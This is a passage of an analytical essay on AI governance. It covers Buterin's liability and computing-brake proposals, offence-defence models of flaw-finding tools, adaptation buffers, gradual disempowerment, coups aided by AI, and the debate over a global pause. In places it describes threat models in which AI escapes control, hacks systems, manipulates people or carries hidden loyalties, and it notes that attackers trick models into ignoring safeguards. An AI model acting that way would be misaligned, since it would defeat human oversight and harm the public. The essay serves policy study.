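If 100 people each give $1, the project receives $10,000 (100²), so the sponsor adds $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the sponsor adds nothing. When the sponsor has too little money, it scales the payments down. The formula favours projects that many people support over projects with one rich backer.

Gitcoin Grants, a funding programme in the Ethereum community, tried this. In its fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community thought harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea. Buterin concludes, in the passage Nielsen quotes, that decentralised groups find it much harder to respond to harms than to reward benefits, and he compares the danger to mob justice. This difficulty helps the case for defensive technology, since an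 air filter works without a vote on whom to punish, but it is less encouraging for the other half of DTD, which requires somebody to decide which technologies to slow.

Quadratic funding also became a popularity contest that neglected the obscure software other projects depend on. In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. He argues that people are bad at large valuations. In one well-known study, respondents offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each juror answers a few randomly chosen questions, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the scheme combines the models in whatever way best matches the jurors' answers. Deep funding may well distribute money more sensibly than quadratic funding, but it does not raise any, so it only partly answers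 Nielsen's question.

### Liability

Buterin found the criticism from people working on AI safety most compelling. They argued that defences might be ready in time if strong AI were 50 years away, but that AI able to match people generally could arrive in three years, and superintelligence three years after that. On that timeline, speeding up defence would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the threat. He admitted that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals.

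Buterin remained wary of detailed regulation. SB-1047, a proposed Californian law, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a training cost of only about $6 million for a leading model. He saw this as a sign that the bill was too closely tailored to the AI models of its time. He also thought militaries were the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and expected any government to exempt its own military from regulation.

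His first proposal was therefore liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause without specifying how they must prevent it. He would start with users, because they decide how to use a model. Users who might have to pay for an AI system's actions would prefer one that reliably does what they ask, which would give developers a reason to build such systems. Some users are too poor to pay or impossible to identify, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers. He likes the idea of a tax on control, under which a company that keeps control of its model owes society more than one that gives up control.

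More unusually, Buterin would consider making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a strong reason to secure their machines before an attack.

Liability is a weak safeguard against the largest disasters, because no company could compensate the victims of a global pandemic. It could also concentrate control. A small clinic that feared a ruinous claim might move its records to a large cloud company with its own security staff and insurance. The records might be safer there, but the clinic would depend on a supplier with far more bargaining power. Buterin acknowledges part of this problem when he warns against imposing liability everywhere, because small innovators need to work without fear of lawsuits.

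### A brake on computing power

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

In the version he describes in most detail, manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The chip would let a machine run only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Because the signatures would not be tied to particular machines, the same set would unlock all of them, and the three bodies could not keep a favoured company's or army's machines running while stopping everyone else's. Inspectors could check the hardware at random.

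The scheme is hard to reconcile with Buterin's distrust of central operators. All three bodies must agree before the machines can run, so any one of them can stop most of the world's AI computing by withholding its signature. A government that gained control of one body could threaten to do this unless its demands were met. If two of the three signatures were enough, no single body could make this threat, but stopping the machines in a real emergency would require two bodies to refuse. The scheme also depends on the honesty of chipmakers.

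Still, this is a narrower power than a licensing authority would have. The signatories could only halt everyone or no one, so they could not give an ally the lead. Buterin contrasts this with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then limit how much hardware China may run. A halt that applies to everyone is consistent with the aim of preventing one side from dominating, even though it fails d/acc's condition against relying on trusted central operators.

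Buterin treats both liability and the brake as stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The time gained would have to go into defending against a hostile AI that might take over by hacking computers, releasing a disease or manipulating people.

Nielsen had already raised a problem that extra time might not solve. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. People repaired the ozone layer after seeing the damage, but such a recipe might leave no chance to respond. Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy would be never to discover it. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but otherwise calls it a good start that does not address the central problem. A pause in computing could postpone the discovery, but Buterin's 2025 essay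 offers no way to prevent it permanently.

### Diffusion and interoperability

Better defences also do little to stop one company from pulling ahead. In 2023 Buterin considered "polytheistic" AI, in which many groups develop many systems and none becomes much stronger than the rest. He doubted that this balance would last, based on his experience of trying to maintain one within Ethereum. Nielsen shared the doubt because information markets so often have one or two winners. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that accelerating growth would widen even a small lead, and that in the worst case one group would make a sudden breakthrough and use it to find all the other improvements first.

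His December 2025 essay "Balance of Power" adds two remedies. The first is compulsory diffusion, which requires whoever holds a technology to let it spread. Such rules can be mild, like the European Union's requirement that new phones share a common charging port, or severe, like an order to hand know-how to competitors. A severe rule could spread production as well as access, but it would need a state strong enough to enforce it, and that state would decide which technologies companies had to share. With AI, an order to share a powerful model could help attackers as much as competitors.

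The second remedy is adversarial interoperability, a term the writer Cory Doctorow popularised for making products that work with an existing product without its maker's permission. An ad blocker, for example, changes how a web page looks whether or not the site's owner approves. In AI, a small firm might write a program that moves a customer's past conversations from a dominant company's assistant to a rival's, even if the dominant company offers no way to export them. Being able to leave easily would give customers more say over the terms of the service. But the program would not help anyone train a frontier model, and the dominant company could try to block it or sue.

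In March 2026 Buterin criticised the political strategy of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Their positions overlap considerably, since the institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and Buterin's brake would make a much longer pause possible. His earlier remarks about laws that quickly become outdated and exempt the military also give reasons to be cautious about relying on legislation. However, his own programme needs politics too. Courts or parliaments would have to establish liability, states would have to compel diffusion, and the brake would need an international agreement that chipmakers could not ignore.

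### Ethereum, AI and the question of interest

On 9 February 2026 Buterin wrote again about the connection between Ethereum and AI, in a post that ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reproduced in part. He was answering a suggestion that he "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence). According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he objected that the phrase suggests doing what somebody else would do two months later anyway, except that you get to be at the top. He proposed four kinds of work instead.

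Buterin wants people to have private access to AI, through models that run on their own computers and payments that do not link one request to the next. He also wants a system in which AI programs pay and hire one another, leave deposits against bad behaviour and settle disputes on Ethereum. He reasons that without a way for AIs from separate organisations to cooperate, the advantage goes to a single organisation that can coordinate all its systems internally. He would also use AI to help people make the many judgements that prediction markets and new voting systems demand, because limited human attention has so far held these systems back.

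The remaining proposal is to use a local AI model to check software. Cryptographers have long advised people to verify everything and trust nobody, but hardly anyone can read all the code they rely on. Before a user approves a payment, the model could inspect it and warn her if the program handling it would do something other than what its website claims.

This partly answers Nielsen's worry about the power of toolmakers, which he thinks open code does little to reduce. He can modify his web browser in principle, but in practice he has to accept it as it is. He foresaw that AI might give users back a little of this control, but only a little, because specifying what you want is a difficult skill. Checking a payment requires less skill than redesigning a browser, so Buterin's proposal may succeed where a broader promise of control would not, although the user must still trust whoever trained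 the model.

Bots that hire bots fit less comfortably with his other views. In 2023 he wanted AI to remain a tool under close human direction. Ten days after the February post, he criticised an autonomous agent built by a pseudonymous developer. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his warning against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. An economy of bots hiring bots could easily lengthen that distance, unless people set the goals and can stop the spending.

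A critic could also argue from the February proposals that d/acc serves the interests of cryptocurrency. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, and people would have more reason to use it if AI programs settled their accounts on it. He openly describes d/acc as an extension of crypto's values to other technologies, and calls crypto communities natural early users and testers. He also says that much of d/acc goes far beyond blockchains, and the list of defences supports this. Air filters, wastewater monitoring and open vaccines need no blockchain, and the computing brake uses one only as an option. The criticism is stronger when applied to the payment system for AI programs, because an ordinary database might do the same job if the participants could agree on who should run it. Buterin would reply that the reason to use a blockchain is to avoid having such an operator, but this holds only if control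 of the blockchain is itself widely spread.

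## Theory: when wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers

Buterin wants technology to make defence easier than attack, but an AI model that helps a hospital find a flaw in its software can help a criminal find the same flaw. Whether wide access makes people safer depends on how much each side gains from the tool, and on how much defenders do with it before attackers get it.

### When both sides search harder

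Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the offence-defence balance can change merely because both sides invest more, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had doubled their resources.

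They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found but the developers and users have not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough to find D. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed any given one of them. The minimums are there because nobody can find more than N flaws.

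If the system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. The figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten each. More searching helps the attacker at first, since the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once the defender has found most of them, the attacker mostly finds flaws the defender already knows about.

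A better tool for finding flaws works like extra effort for whoever has it. Suppose each side can find two of the ten flaws by hand, so the attacker expects to have 1.6 zero-days. If both sides get a tool that lets them find five, the attacker expects 2.5, and wide access leaves people less safe. If the tool lets both find eight, the figure returns to 1.6, so wide access makes people safer only if the tool finds more than eight.

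If only the defender has the eight-flaw tool, however, the attacker expects 0.4 zero-days. This is an argument for gated access, in which a developer lets only approved users have a model or tool. But the developer then decides who counts as a defender. If attackers obtain the tool anyway, a software maker the developer turned away faces 6.4 expected zero-days, the worst case of all.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that flaws never become harder to find and that nobody introduces new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions. Defenders even benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. But defenders' long-run advantage depends on finding flaws faster than programmers add them, which could become harder if AI also leads people to write much more software.

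A more serious simplification is that the model treats everyone who wants the flaws fixed as one defender and stops counting a flaw once that defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write the fix and every user has to install it.

Nor does heavy investment always end up favouring defence. The pattern appears when a defender who fully covers one point is safe there, and can eventually afford to cover every point. A warship that relies on interceptor missiles probably can't do this. If it spreads D interceptors evenly over A incoming missiles, the expected number of hits is:

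E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. If P is one half and Q is 1, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. The ship cannot solve this by launching far more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work, along with phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access. Their result for software flaws is therefore little evidence about either.

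### Cheaper computing

Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) identify two effects of such savings. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance, which also benefits the companies that already lead.

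They write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing for training. Performance for a given i rises over time because a dollar buys more computing and better algorithms need less of it.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and that cost falls tenfold every two years. A company with $100 million can train the model now, a firm with $10 million can do so in two years, and a small group with $1 million can do so in four. By then, the first company can spend its $100 million on a model that would cost $10 billion to train with today's chips and algorithms, so it will still discover new capabilities first.

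The lead can also widen. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the growth among the largest investors, and these companies increasingly keep their better algorithms to themselves. But the lead shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders can barely improve while others catch up. Even then, a leading company may keep its customers if its model is built into software they already use.

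Thousands of groups may therefore be able to produce a model as good as the leader's old one. The industry could still stay as concentrated as before, or become more so, because only a few companies can produce the newest models.

The leaders' advantage can help defenders. A frontier company could use its newest model to find flaws before criminals with an older model can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, it could run many more copies than they could. But this protection depends on the leader staying ahead, which is also what makes concentration a concern. Pilz and colleagues add that companies may not build such defences unprompted, and that governments may have to pay for them. Some tools would need access to sensitive networks, and a tool that protects people from manipulation by AI might have to monitor their private messages.

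### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier ones. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner proposes using this time to prepare instead of trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading, which she thinks would be ineffective and harmful to freedom.

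Toner's reasoning follows from the access effect. A government can follow progress at the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But a model that could help a novice attack the power grid stays dangerous after better models appear, and it becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

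She would use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models' abilities into common security software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. To guard against biological threats, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. Many of these measures need no AI, so defenders could carry them out without access to a frontier model.

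Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner. Toner approves of the usual pattern of delay, in which the newest models stay private and comparable open ones follow months or years later. Forecasting gives defenders more time without prolonging a company's exclusive control, which is an advantage for anyone worried about concentration of power.

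Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all. She is also less hopeful about using this strategy against AI systems that escape human control, a danger people have no experience handling.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

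*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to sort the measures society could take during a buffer. It traces harm from an AI system through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Restrictions on models act on the first two. Adaptation takes the available AI as given and acts on the later stages through avoidance, defence and remedy.

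In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign state. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding employees' contact details or making punishment more likely. Defence reduces the chance that the attempt succeeds. The company could train staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a theft. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer may not know which designs to trust.

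For attacks on critical infrastructure, avoidance could include international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, and defence could include AI that finds and repairs flaws. Remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the electricity grid. Remedies like backup generators suit a strategy of spreading capacity particularly well, because they help however good the attacker's model is and hospitals that own them don't need a frontier company's permission to use them. However, somebody has to pay for equipment that may go unused for years.

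Bernardi and colleagues present the scheme as a way to find options and do not claim that any particular measure works. To choose among the options, they propose a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure the results. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

Each round may be slow, because officials, companies and the public may not share an understanding of the problem, the responsible institutions may lack money or skilled staff, and countries may fail to coordinate. For example, it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. AI makes this cycle harder, because new risks may appear before people have dealt with the old ones.

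### How much repair fits into the buffer

A calculation with an invented repair rate shows how much the length of a buffer matters. Suppose a new frontier model can find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders start work at once and repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After t months, the share still exposed is:

exposed share = 0.5^(t/3)

After four months, about 40 per cent of the systems are still exposed. After seven months, the figure is about 20 per cent.

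Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a seven-month lag on a narrower test, in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. Neither figure measures skill at hacking, so the time defenders have to prepare before open-weight models catch up in that skill could be different.

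The gap could well be longer. Epoch AI's four-month figure rises to six under a stricter definition of catching up, and *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But attackers don't always have to wait for an open-weight model, because they may trick a closed model into ignoring its safeguards, or steal it. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

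The calculation also assumes that defenders start immediately. If they need two months to get access to the new model and organise the work, a four-month buffer leaves two months for repairs, and 63 per cent of systems are still exposed when it ends. If a good forecast lets them start two months early, they have six months for repairs, and 25 per cent are still exposed.

How much this reduces harm depends on the attack. For ordinary theft, cutting the exposed share from 40 to 20 per cent roughly halves the number of possible victims. In a closely connected electricity grid, one exposed control system might be enough to cause a blackout.

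### Slow and unequal defenders

If repairs take longer, a few extra months achieve much less:

| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Exposed after four months | Exposed after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 1 year | 79% | 67% |
| 3 years | 93% | 87% |

Some defences are slower than any of these. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. These are extreme cases, but governments that run old equipment in power stations or hospitals may face similar but shorter delays.

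An average repair rate can also hide large differences between defenders. Suppose well-staffed companies own 80 per cent of vulnerable systems and repair half of those remaining every month, while small clinics and water utilities own the other 20 per cent and take a year to repair half of theirs. After four months, only about 21 per cent of all the systems are still exposed, compared with 40 per cent in the first example, but the clinics and utilities own about three-quarters of them. After seven months, 14 per cent are still exposed, and the clinics and utilities own more than 95 per cent of those.

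Attackers can look for defenders who lack the staff to fix their flaws. A clinic with no security staff gains little from free access to even an excellent flaw-finding tool, because nobody there has time to install the fixes. Money for technicians may protect it better than wider access to AI. Automatic updates would also help, since one supplier could fix the software at thousands of clinics overnight, though the clinics would then depend on that supplier.

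### When defence needs factories and buildings

In biology, a better model may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable system for predicting protein structure may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. People would still have to test, manufacture and deliver any cure it found. Prevention can also be slow. If a programme installed air filters in half of the remaining buildings every three years, 93 per cent would still lack them after four months and 87 per cent after seven.

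Attackers also face physical obstacles, since a pathogen design is harmless until somebody makes the pathogen. Controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders could stop some attackers even when the necessary knowledge is widely available. Bernardi and colleagues class these as avoidance measures. These measures could take effect faster than a vaccine because they need suppliers to cooperate, whereas a vaccine has to reach the whole population. They would do less against an attacker who already had the materials. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens, and that work on protection should start at once.

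Generous and colleagues are less confident that preparation will happen or be enough. They considered a distributed system of rapid countermeasures, safeguards on AI models and stronger action against people seeking dangerous weapons, but found no satisfactory response to a world where very many people could create potent threats. Governments have historically been reluctant to pay for protection against dangers that may never occur.

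Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of a capability if it strongly favours attackers and no adequate defence is available. Governments would want the means to do this in place early, because nobody can recall a model's parameters after a developer publishes them.

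## Theory: would spreading AI capability prevent domination or add danger?

A government that can stop a dangerous AI model from spreading can also keep the model for itself. People who want to spread AI capability fear this more than misuse, and their argument rests on three premises:

1. Anyone with a large enough lead in AI may use it to dominate everybody else.
2. The attempt is less likely to succeed if many others have capable AI, because they can deter, expose or resist it.
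3. The harm those others do with AI will be smaller than the harm they prevent.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the computer scientist Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He thinks competition between several companies with closed models is much less risky than a single dominant laboratory, and that open-weight models add protection. He also wants developers to use their AI systems to check other developers' systems.

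Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes a case in which depending on one supplier went badly. In June 2026 the United States government shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. It used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Allied countries also lost the model, and Leicht says officials had not seriously considered the effect on them. Wider access alone would not have helped these countries, because they already had access to the model but no control over it.

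Producing a substitute is much harder. Leicht writes that middle powers have tried for years without getting near the frontier, and that even companies close to it are struggling. This matters for the second premise because, if the best model gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a country with the fifth-best model may be unable to deter or resist anything. Leicht acknowledges the opposing view that a close follower might be good enough.

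Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. But the third premise could also fail if a model helped one of its many users cause a catastrophe.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with metal, glass and a source of electricity.

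The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems. People's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

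Some invented numbers show why a few such people could be enough. Suppose a million people can use a destructive technology, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Police who stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, or a defence that defeated 99 of every 100 attacks, would cut this risk to about 1 per cent a year, which still adds up to about 39 per cent over fifty years. To keep the fifty-year risk to 1 per cent, either alone would have to stop all but one attempt in 5,000. But if only a hundred people could use the technology, the fifty-year risk would be about 0.5 per cent even without police or defences.

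That is a strong argument for restriction, but the calculation leaves out what the hundred might do to everyone else. If their exclusive control had a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, the risk over fifty years would be about 40 per cent. Bostrom recognises that the surveillance and global governance needed to protect a vulnerable world could also support a tyranny. Naam makes this danger his main objection to central prevention.

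The hypothesis also covers dangers from states. If whoever strikes first wins, two governments that both want peace may each attack because they fear the other will. Giving more countries powerful AI could then make war more likely, so the deterrence in the second premise works only if a country can survive an attack and retaliate.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) doubt that defence can succeed in every relevant field. Defenders might secure most of the world's software and still have no defence against an engineered disease. If defence had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in each of five independent fields, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

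*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives another reason for central prevention. A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from training rather than hand-written code. Training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, which nobody can simply correct when something goes wrong. The paper considers this method highly prone to producing systems whose aims conflict with people's interests. If so, every additional developer at the frontier adds another chance for such a system to escape control, however good the developer's intentions. The paper adds that a halt would reduce misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people who are not worried about loss of control might support one too.

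Buterin has defended a more limited restriction. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately left advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026) reports that he supported the decision because it restricted what people could do with the model rather than who could use it. He feared a society that gave people different levels of access based on their credentials and nationality, though he also wanted as much time as possible to repair old software.

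This approach treats users equally, but its protection ends if someone trains the missing skills back into the model, which anyone who downloads its parameters can try to do. Defenders also lose the model's ability to exploit flaws, which can help them find out which flaws are urgent.

### Losing influence without a usurper

The argument for spreading AI assumes that the dominating power would be a person, company or government. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without any such actor dominating them. Like Drago and Laine, they start from institutions' declining need for people, but they consider culture as well as the economy and the state.

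Competition could erode people's influence even if most of them disliked the result. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. If a country's companies fall behind, its government has less money and may automate its own offices to keep up. AI systems may also produce more of what people read and watch, including arguments about whether to slow automation. People might otherwise have used politics to correct the economy, or culture to correct politics, but their influence would weaken in all three at once.

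This differs from the intelligence curse because it doesn't require any ruler to stop investing in people. It is also hard to detect with the usual measures of concentration. Ten companies with equal market shares have an HHI of only 1,000, but if AI systems make all ten companies' important decisions, people outside the companies may have no more influence than they would over a monopoly. Adding an eleventh company would lower the index and could increase the pressure to automate.

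The argument is compatible with making AI widely available. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence humans retain, limiting AI's role in important decisions and strengthening the ways people can take part in them. AI that helped citizens understand a budget or negotiate with an employer could support this. But giving everybody an assistant would not stop competitors from handing decisions to AI. Preventing that would take rules that bind all of them. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on reasoning rather than a measured trend, and its weakest step may be the assumption that voters would fail to agree on such rules while they still had power.

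Some people in the industry already expect AI to take over much decision-making. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* discusses plans to let AI take charge and quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who says organisations tend to hand more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people should stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz welcomes this aim but points out that achieving it requires a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

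### Checks inside companies and governments

Wide access to AI may do little against a coup from inside. For example, citizens with capable chatbots cannot stop a president whose automated army obeys only him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore direct the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* mainly at the organisations that build and use the strongest systems.

They want developers to add rules against helping with coups to the documents that govern a model's behaviour, and to audit models for hidden loyalties. Strong security would make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model or steal it. Developers would also tell outsiders what their models can do and what they themselves use their computing power for. Several independent parties would have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group could keep them to itself.

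Governments would require these measures through contracts or legislation. They would buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to follow the law, and make sure no one person could direct enough of it to seize power. The three researchers would avoid a single national AI project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks, and would build protections against a coup into any such project.

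These checks spread control much more selectively than an open-weight release does. A court, a legislative committee and a rival company might all examine a model without millions of people being able to run it. Such inspection may do more than wide access to prevent a power grab that depends on secrecy, because an outsider with a good model still cannot inspect a laboratory's private servers. However, the checks depend on the independence of the people who carry them out. A president who appoints the auditors and rewrites the rules can meet the formal requirements without facing real scrutiny.

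Placing evaluators inside companies is one way to make outside checks more independent. In the essay *total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR writes that the evaluation organisation is working on third-party audits. The writer is particularly enthusiastic about embedding evaluators, and warns that anything less than full transparency about AI research would make it harder to know whether powerful systems deserve trust. If progress accelerates sharply, a small lead could become overwhelming before an annual audit takes place.

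In December 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had agreed to allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Their value will depend on what they can see, whom they can tell and whether the company can dismiss them.

### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

In late 2026 these disagreements became a public argument about what people who fear superintelligence should do if they work for a company trying to build it. The essayist Scott Alexander began it with *Against SURA*, which criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). By his definition, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), SURA holds that companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if others continue, that their worried employees should resign whether or not they work on safety, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if rivals do not.

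Alexander prefers a global pause or slowdown, which he calls Plan A after a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Alexander (2026), *Introducing Plan A*, explains how the United States and China could reach an agreement without trusting each other. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both could inspect. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

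The two governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use these to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Under Plan A, everyone in the world could use the resulting AI, but the two governments would keep most of the control, and other countries would have little say in the rules.

Critics called its chip rules Orwellian. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. The comparison reasonably answers the fear that inspectors would search ordinary homes. It is less reassuring about the software that would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time, because pharmacy inspectors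 have no comparable power to shut down another country's economy.

Alexander also concedes that the arrangement could not last forever. Once researchers can train a dangerous AI on university hardware, anyone could hide the machines, and stopping people from training one might take authoritarian measures. Plan A would then face the same problem as Bostrom's vulnerable world, so its backers want to finish the safety work within a couple of decades.

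Alexander calls the scenario without a global pause Plan C. Companies keep racing, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the leading companies take safety seriously. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, Plan A is the best option but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes come from carrying out Plan C well. Plan C gets worse if the most safety-minded staff leave the leading laboratories. Alexander would support Plan A while preparing for Plan C.

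A simple calculation shows what the argument turns on. Let q be the chance of a global pause without SURA, and δ the amount by which SURA raises that chance. Let a be the chance of a good outcome with a pause, c the chance without one, and ε the amount by which SURA lowers c. Then:

net benefit of SURA = δ(a − c) − (1 − q − δ)ε

Suppose q is 20 per cent, a is 90 per cent and c is 70 per cent, and resignations would lower c by five percentage points. SURA is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause by more than 16 points. If c is instead 30 per cent, a rise of about 6 points is enough. The worse someone thinks Plan C would go, the more sense it makes to resign and campaign.

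Alexander is fairly hopeful about Plan C. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and thinks a very good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought it extremely unrealistic to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees, however, about how resigning would affect Plan C. A mass departure might damage it, but he expects moderate versions of SURA to help it on balance. This makes ε negative, so SURA would be worthwhile even if it did not raise the chance of a pause. Alexander thinks SURA could also make a pause less likely, which would make δ negative. Neither has measured the effect of a resignation on either plan.

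Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He does not treat this as an absolute rule, and he thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they appear to.

### A race among careful laboratories

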